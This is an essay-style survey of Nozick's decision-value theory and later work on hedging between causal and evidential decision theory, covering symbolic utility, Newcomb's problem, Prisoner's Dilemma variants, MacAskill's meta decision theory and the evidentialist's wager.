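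Nozick cites the history of Calvinism to support his change of mind. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing they did could change this, but they looked for signs in how they lived that they had been chosen. A well-known body of work connects this attitude to the rise of capitalism. This history is good evidence that people act on evidential reasons, but not that they ought to. Schmidtz and Wright use Calvin to make the opposite point. Suppose predetermined grace both gets people into heaven and gives them a neurotic urge to be devout, and suppose a life of parties is more fun. They say that the calculation that recommends devotion then gives the wrong answer.

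There are two ways to reduce this problem. One is the "tickle" defence, which would put d close to zero but would also remove much of the evidential case for one-boxing. The other is to use a much lower We in medical cases, as Nozick's flexible weights allow. He would then need to say why evidential reasons count for more in Newcomb's problem. If the only reason is that the predictor is more mysterious than inheritance, doubt about causation explains the difference, which leaves less for We to explain.

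### Symbolic utility

Nozick then adds a third term to the formula:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

SU(A) is the symbolic utility of the act. When an act stands for something beyond itself, Nozick thinks part of the value of that thing passes back to the act. His examples include compulsive hand-washing, which may symbolise the removal of guilt, and moral conduct, which may symbolise being a rational creature that gives itself laws. He also suggests that people keep supporting some anti-drug measures despite evidence that they don't work, because the measures symbolise reducing drug use. He thinks symbolic value can be dangerous when an act's actual effects are terrible, and that a rational person would look for a less harmful act with much the same meaning.

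Nozick treats the symbolic connection between acts and ordinary utility as a new kind, alongside the causal and evidential ones. He keeps it separate because symbolic utility needn't follow the rules of expected value. A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal doesn't always have a tenth of the symbolic utility of reaching it, and may not symbolise the goal at all. He also wants to be able to weight symbolic considerations differently in different kinds of decision.

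Symbolic utility could matter in Newcomb's problem, since Nozick suspects that some two-boxers care a great deal about being rational by their own lights. Suppose a two-boxer has a We of 0.1, which would normally give a break-even amount of $98,000. She will take both boxes at $1,000 only if two-boxing has an additional symbolic value worth more than $97,000 to her after weighting. If that value is $98,000 or more, she will also take both boxes for a dollar. So if the symbolic value is the same in both cases, it can explain why she two-boxes for $1,000 but not for a dollar only if it falls within a range of about $1,000. Nozick could say that taking both boxes for a dollar symbolises something else, but that would make the account even harder to test.

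Reviewers were divided on this part of the theory. Hacking welcomed the puzzles it raises but said most of Nozick's suggestions left him cold. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in his *Reason* review "Evolution in Action", called the answer to Newcomb's problem "strikingly eclectic". He was more enthusiastic about symbolic utility and said theories that omit it have tunnel vision.

Wesley Cooper gives the fullest defence of decision-value in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008). He starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which showed how to measure a person's utilities from her preferences between bets. Ramsey needed the bets to depend on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the person in itself. If it does matter to her, her preferences reflect her attitude to the proposition as well as to the prize. Cooper argues that symbolic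 utility resembles the value of propositions that are not neutral. He infers that it belongs to the apparatus from which we construct expected utility, and that we can't reduce it to expected utility or ignore it. He concludes that decision-value should replace expected utility as the central idea of decision theory, with expected utility kept as an approximation that is good enough when nothing symbolic is at stake.

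This fits well with Nozick's view, since he wants to measure utilities in situations where acts have no relevant symbolic or evidential connections. But the need to keep symbolic value out of the measurements doesn't show that we should add it back with its own weight. Cooper's argument also supports Ws much more than We. Even when nothing symbolic is at stake, someone facing the two boxes still has to decide which kind of expected utility to use.

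### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Nozick applies the same method to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating if you think the other person is enough like you, because your cooperation is then evidence that she will cooperate too.

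Nozick compares two versions with the same structure. These are your payoffs in each, in units of utility, and the other person's payoffs mirror them. He describes mutual cooperation in the second version as only slightly better than mutual defection, which is set here at 2.

| | Version 1: other cooperates | Version 1: other defects | Version 2: other cooperates | Version 2: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
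| **You cooperate** | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | −200 |
| **You defect** | 1,001 | 1 | 500 | 2 |

Nozick expects us to think it rational to cooperate in version 1 and defect in version 2. He takes this as further support for decision-value, since neither theory alone seems to allow for the change.

Version 1 is Newcomb's problem with the payoffs divided by 1,000. If the other person has a 0.99 probability of choosing as you do, you should cooperate at any We above 0.00102, the same threshold as before. In version 2, though, even a pure evidential theorist would usually defect. Cooperating gets her only 1 more than defecting if the choices match and 700 less if they don't, so she should cooperate only if the probability of a match is above about 0.9986. Somebody with complete confidence in evidential decision theory could therefore cooperate in version 1 and defect in version 2, just as she could two-box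 at $900,000 if she doubted the predictor.

Nozick's claim is more distinctive when a match is certain. Evidential decision theory then favours cooperating in version 2 by 1, while causal decision theory favours defecting by at least 202. A person who maximises decision-value will defect unless her We is above about 0.995. Nozick considers the objection that if both people are sure to do the same thing, they should obviously do what is better for both. He replies that knowing the choices will match doesn't entitle you to exclude the other two outcomes before you start reasoning, because the reasoning that leads both people to the same choice may depend on all four. He also wonders whether anyone is ever completely confident in a probability of 1 when so much is at stake. The first reply is a fair criticism of a common shortcut, but it doesn't give an evidential theorist a reason to defect.

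Nozick also applies decision-value to cases where the same two people play repeatedly. David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that a small probability that the other player will cooperate can make it rational to start by cooperating, to encourage her. Nozick points out that if maximising decision-value is rational, two fully rational players can each have some reason to expect cooperation, so this small probability need not come from a suspicion that the other player is not fully rational. How much cooperation follows depends on the weights, and he offers only some first assumptions from which one might derive a sharper result.

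Symbolic utility gives people a further reason to cooperate, since cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. According to *Nozick's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, he argued that adding the value of cooperating to the payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player if the other cooperates too.

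Nozick anticipated something like this. He argues that you can't simply add a fixed amount to the payoffs for cooperating, because what the act symbolises depends on the whole situation. Cooperating expresses something about you because you could have done better by defecting, and if you change the payoffs so that you couldn't, the act may lose its meaning. That is a good reason to keep a record of the original payoffs. But it doesn't fully answer Gaus, because someone who prefers to cooperate, all things considered, doesn't face the conflict that made the game a dilemma.

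## Uncertainty between theories, or two legitimate kinds of reason

The weights in the decision-value formula can mean two different things. On the confidence reading, only one theory of choice is correct, and each weight is your degree of confidence that a given theory is that one. On the force reading, causal and evidential reasons both count, and the weights measure how much each counts.

Nozick starts with the confidence reading. He suggests that a prudent person who doesn't know which principle is right will hedge her bets. He then wants to make the stronger claim that neither principle is adequate alone, and that our trouble isn't just that we haven't yet found a knockdown argument for the correct one.

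An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows the difference. The visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. A time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000 that explains the correct decision theory so clearly that every reader accepts it. The book costs $5, and you will forget its contents after you choose which boxes to take. Should you buy it?

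With p = 0.99, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives in EEU, and two-boxing is better by one life in CEU. Someone evenly split between the theories would one-box without the book, and she would have a 50% chance of making a mistake that costs one life. So on the confidence reading the book is worth half a life to her, and $5 is a bargain. A person who simply follows one of the theories should keep her $5 and choose at once. On the force reading, there is no fact about which theory is right for the book to reveal, though it might still correct her weights. Most people would surely pay, which suggests that they think the question has an answer. (The answer could turn out to be decision-value, of course.)

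Both readings predict the same break-even amounts, so the switching doesn't support the move to the force reading. Nozick says that each theory captures legitimate reasons "of a sort", but that is the claim that needs support. The closest he comes to arguing for it is his discussion of the pills.

### What the pills show

Nozick's pills turn people into consistent followers of one theory, and which pill is worth taking depends on the problems a person will face. Suppose a woman will face one standard Newcomb problem, whose predictor has not yet examined her, and n cases like the inherited disease, in each of which an evidential reasoner would give up a benefit worth $1,000. She can expect the evidential pill to gain her $979,000 more than the causal pill in the Newcomb problem and to lose her $1,000n in the other cases. By causal reasoning, she should therefore take the evidential pill if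 n is below 979.

A pill that made people follow decision-value might do better than a pill for either causal or evidential decision theory. Suppose that in the disease cases, taking the benefit is evidence of disease, and this evidence lowers expected value by 100 times the benefit. Then anyone whose evidential weight (We) is between 0.00102 and 0.01 will one-box in the standard problem and still take the benefit in every disease case. This is probably the best argument for adjustable weights.

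In Carnap's continuum of inductive methods, a parameter λ determines how much observed frequencies affect predictions. If r of the first t balls drawn from an urn of red and white balls are red, the probability that the next one is red is (r + λ/2)/(t + λ). After eight reds in ten draws, that is 0.8 if λ is 0, 0.75 if λ is 2, and close to 0.5 if λ is very large. Which λ predicts best depends on how regular the world is, just as the best weights depend on which decisions arise. Nozick thinks evolution may already have partly set both λ and the weights.

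The comparison fails because the two kinds of success differ. An inductive method that suits the world gives you better predictions, which is the method's purpose. Taking the evidential pill benefits you only because the predictor rewards a disposition to one-box. This is the causal theorists' usual objection that Newcomb problems reward irrationality. Nozick quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of it but doesn't consider it as an objection to the pill argument.

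The argument also proves too much, because if doing well in some possible world gave a principle legitimate force, almost every principle would have some. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average, and he describes a sequence of choices in which evidential theory predictably does worse than causal theory.

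### Meta decision theory

The philosopher William MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, keeps the confidence reading. He proposes that decision theory should take account of uncertainty about decision theory itself, offers only a brief motivation for this, and concentrates on what follows if it is right. The simplest version of the idea, meta decision theory, tells you to maximise meta expected value:

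MEV(A) = P(CDT) × CEU(A) + P(EDT) × EEU(A)

P(CDT) and P(EDT) are your degrees of confidence in causal and evidential decision theory. The formula looks just like Nozick's but has a different purpose. In the online post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill describes decision-value as another first-order theory that competes with the causal and evidential ones. Meta decision theory is for deciding what to do when you are unsure which of these theories is right.

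This gives the confidence reading some advantages. It explains where the weights come from and why we should add the two terms together, as in any expected value. It also removes the double counting that worried Nozick. Causal and evidential theory both give full value to the lazy student's better chance of passing, so if the weights are probabilities that sum to one, the benefit counts once. On the force reading, all of this needs a separate explanation.

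MacAskill motivates hedging with two High-Stakes Predictor cases, which he and his colleagues restate using doses of a cure. In Case I, the visible box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. In Case II, the visible box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing.

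| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Case I: one-boxing** | 1,000,000 lives | Nothing |
| **Case I: two-boxing** | 1,000,000 lives + gum | Gum |
| **Case II: one-boxing** | 1,000,000 lives + gum | Nothing |
| **Case II: two-boxing** | 2,000,000 lives + gum | 1,000,000 lives |

Intuitively, you should one-box in Case I and two-box in Case II. But causal theory recommends two-boxing in both cases, and evidential theory supposedly recommends one-boxing in both. Meta decision theory gives the intuitive answer in both cases, because the options differ in value only by the gum according to causal theory in Case I and according to evidential theory in Case II.

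However, Case II works only if the predictor is practically infallible. With p = 0.99, one-boxing saves 990,000 lives in evidential expectation and two-boxing saves 1,010,000, so evidential theory also favours two-boxing. If a stick of gum is worth a millionth of a life, evidential theory favours one-boxing only if the predictor's chance of error is below about one in two trillion. A commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* raised a similar objection, that remaining doubt about the predictor is enough to explain the intuition. Case I has a similar weakness because even the faintest suspicion that your choice influences the box outweighs a stick of gum.

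Replacing the gum with the means to save 10,000 lives is a better test. Evidential theory then favours one-boxing in Case II if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.5%, and a causal theorist would need roughly a 1% suspicion of influence to one-box in Case I. Anyone whose intuitions stay the same after this change can more strongly claim to be hedging between theories, although a 1% suspicion is not outlandish.

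MacAskill and colleagues add two cases at the ends of Nozick's series. In Almost Equal Amounts, the visible box holds $980,000, the opaque box holds $1 million or nothing, and p is 0.99. Both acts have an EEU of $990,000, but two-boxing has a CEU $980,000 higher. In Empty Box, the visible box holds nothing, so both acts have the same CEU, but one-boxing has an EEU $980,000 higher. Even someone 90% confident in evidential theory should apparently two-box in Almost Equal Amounts, because the acts are equally good on that theory and two-boxing is much better on causal theory. By the same reasoning, someone 90% confident in causal theory should apparently one-box in Empty Box.

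Both cases are hard to resist because neither requires us to compare stakes between theories. But they support something weaker than full hedging. A person could follow her favourite theory in every case and consult the other only to break ties. Each theory also permits both two-boxing in Almost Equal Amounts and one-boxing in Empty Box, but neither can explain why she should choose this way.

MacAskill also uses hedging to explain two well-known counterexamples. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking is harmless. Most people think you should smoke if you enjoy it, contrary to evidential theory. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost sure that he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he shouldn't press it, contrary to the standard form of causal theory.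 On MacAskill's account, the evidential stakes are much higher relative to the causal ones in Paul's case than in the Smoking Lesion, because pressing the button would give Paul near-conclusive evidence that he will die. A little confidence in evidential theory is therefore enough to favor not pressing, so most people's verdict about Paul is weak evidence that evidential theory is true.

### Comparing stakes

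Hedging between theories in the full sense requires a common scale. Finding one is a serious problem in ethics, where it is hard to compare the badness of five deaths on a utilitarian view with the wrongness of violating a duty on another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is easier in decision theory. Causal and evidential decision theory both take your values as given and differ only in the probabilities they use to weight them, so both can use the same value function. Differences in expected utility between two acts are then in the same units under both theories.

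MacAskill and colleagues use the Evil Twin case to answer the objection that this scale favours evidential theory. The objection draws on an analogy with two moral theories, one that values total welfare and one that values average welfare. If we stipulate that they agree about a world with one person, an extra unit of welfare for everyone in a world of n people is worth n times as much on the total view, which therefore almost always outweighs the average view. In the Evil Twin case, the visible box holds $10,000 for charity and the opaque stake is $20,000, with p = 0.99. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts, always chooses as you do, and gives his money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The twin halves the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves the causal stakes at $10,000.

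The reply succeeds, but the twin is unnecessary, because the evidential stakes are $400 lower than the causal ones even without him. In any ordinary Newcomb problem with p = 0.99, the causal stakes are higher than the evidential ones once the visible amount exceeds 49% of the opaque box's possible prize, so the shared scale doesn't inherently favor either theory.

### A package of two choices

A commenter on *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* who had worked on this with MacAskill noted that if you hedge and face two Newcomb problems at once, you should sometimes one-box in one and two-box in the other, although every first-order theory agrees that this is wrong. He thought this counted against the first-order theories.

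Suppose you face two Newcomb problems, one with $1,000 in the visible box and the other with $900,000. Each has its own prediction, a possible $1 million in the opaque box and p = 0.99. You give the two theories equal weight. The figures below compare each package of choices with two-boxing in both problems.

| Package | Change in CEU | Change in EEU | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box in both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
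| One-box at $1,000, two-box at $900,000 | −$1,000 | +$979,000 | +$489,000 |
| Two-box at $1,000, one-box at $900,000 | −$900,000 | +$80,000 | −$410,000 |
| One-box in both | −$901,000 | +$1,059,000 | +$79,000 |

The mixed package in the second row is the best by a wide margin. But according to causal theory, you could do $1,000 better by two-boxing in both, and according to evidential theory, you could do $80,000 better by one-boxing in both. If either theory is correct, you know that choosing the mixed package is a mistake.

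That needn't be a fault. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor with three drugs. One will partly cure her patient, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, but she can't tell the last two apart. She should prescribe the partial cure, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. The hedger is in a similar position, and by either theory she pays at most $80,000 to avoid a much larger loss.

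On the confidence reading, she can say that one of her two choices is probably a mistake, that she doesn't know which, and that she was still right to choose as she did. On the force reading, neither choice is a mistake, and there is no further sense in which she ought to have treated the problems alike. The confidence reading seems closer to how an undecided person would think, but someone who already finds both kinds of reason compelling may well prefer the force reading.

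### Which "ought", and how many levels?

The doctor is uncertain about facts. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, among others, have argued that uncertainty about moral principles doesn't change what you ought to do in the same way. Defenders of moral hedging often answer that the correct moral theory determines what you morally ought to do, while your moral uncertainty affects what it is rational to do. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this answer seems unavailable here, because causal and evidential decision theory are already theories of rationality.

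Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* defends moral hedging on the view that what it is rational to do depends on how objectively valuable you believe your options are. This helps less with Newcomb's problem, because causal and evidential theorists can agree about the value of every outcome and still disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating "evidential utilitarianism" and "causal utilitarianism" as two moral theories, which can then differ over how valuable the options are. This helps people who are trying to do good, but not someone who just wants the money.

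If you combine the principles because you doubt each one, you may also face a regress, since you can doubt the combination too. Nozick raises this in a footnote and answers that any other definite principle you have some confidence in should go into the weighting as well.

His answer works better than one might expect. Take someone who is 60% confident in causal theory and 40% in evidential theory. She is 90% confident that she should hedge, but gives 10% to My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on whichever theory you find most probable. For her, that means causal theory alone. That 10% raises the causal weight from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If she has the same doubt one level up, where her favourite rule is plain hedging, the weight becomes 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.636. Further levels barely change the weight, which settles at 7/11. Her break-even amount is then about $356,000,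 down from $392,000.

This calculation places My Favourite Theory on the common scale, a move its defenders may well reject. With other rules, the recommendation can flip at every level of the regress and never settle. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge but assume for their purposes that it has a solution.

According to a commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick faces no regress, since his weights don't represent uncertainty. This is perhaps the best reason to adopt the force reading. But the advantage disappears once you have doubts about decision-value or the size of the weights, because you then need a way to act on those doubts too.

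### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue from hedging that altruists should usually follow evidential theory. In the problem with ten doses of the cure, your choice is evidence about what similar people elsewhere will choose, now and in the far future. Causal theory ignores this because you can't affect them, but under evidential theory every such person adds to the stakes. If you have 1% confidence in evidential theory, you should one-box when the evidential stakes are more than 99 times the causal ones. Your choice alone gives a ratio of only 8.8. But if your one-boxing is evidence that raises each similar person's probability of one-boxing by one percentage point, 1,025 people facing the same problem are enough to raise the ratio to 99. The future may contain vastly more people than that. The argument also works in an infinite universe, provided that we can still rank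 most infinite worlds.

The argument depends on how those people reason and what they value. Some might tend to choose the opposite of what you choose, and others might reason as you do but want the opposite outcome. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if these opponents exactly balanced your allies. If opponents were in the majority, evidential theory would recommend two-boxing, and its stakes would still be higher. But the stakes can cancel without an exact balance, because if you have no idea which group is larger, your choice is no evidence of a better or worse outcome overall. MacAskill and colleagues therefore need a reason to expect more allies than opponents. They offer an inductive one, which is that you have no particular grounds for thinking you are unusual.

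*ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post about cooperating with distant agents who reason as you do, raises a related difficulty. You might be so deeply uncertain about the value of what your choice indicates that you can't assign it an expected value. That uncertainty would probably carry over to your overall assessment of the options, so you would get no clear guidance from the wager.

Another reply is that evidential theory deserves no confidence at all. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives…* argues that this is true of any theory that gives a plainly wrong answer to even one problem. Its example is XOR Blackmail. A reliable predictor sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will respond to the letter by paying $1,000. Under evidential theory you should pay, because paying is good evidence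 that you have no termites, even though it does nothing to get rid of them. One commenter replied that by this standard perhaps no decision theory deserves any confidence. MacAskill and colleagues also say that the wager doesn't need evidential theory, because it works equally well for functional decision theory, which also takes account of similar agents but under which you should not pay the blackmailer.

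The wager requires so little confidence in evidential theory that this is itself a problem. If a billion similar people faced the same problem, the wager would succeed given anything above about one chance in 88 million that evidential theory is right. MacAskill regards such domination by tiny probabilities as a general difficulty for acting under uncertainty about principles. In the comments on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, he suggests that anyone who would solve it elsewhere by limiting how much stakes can count should do the same when weighing decision theories. With a low enough limit, however, adding more people would stop helping the wager.

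Davis (2025) argues in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* that the evidence for particular ways of handling uncertainty about principles is weak. He is criticizing confident rankings of charitable causes, but the criticism also applies to the wager. An altruist who is 99% confident in causal theory and follows My Favourite Theory will two-box, however many people like her there are.
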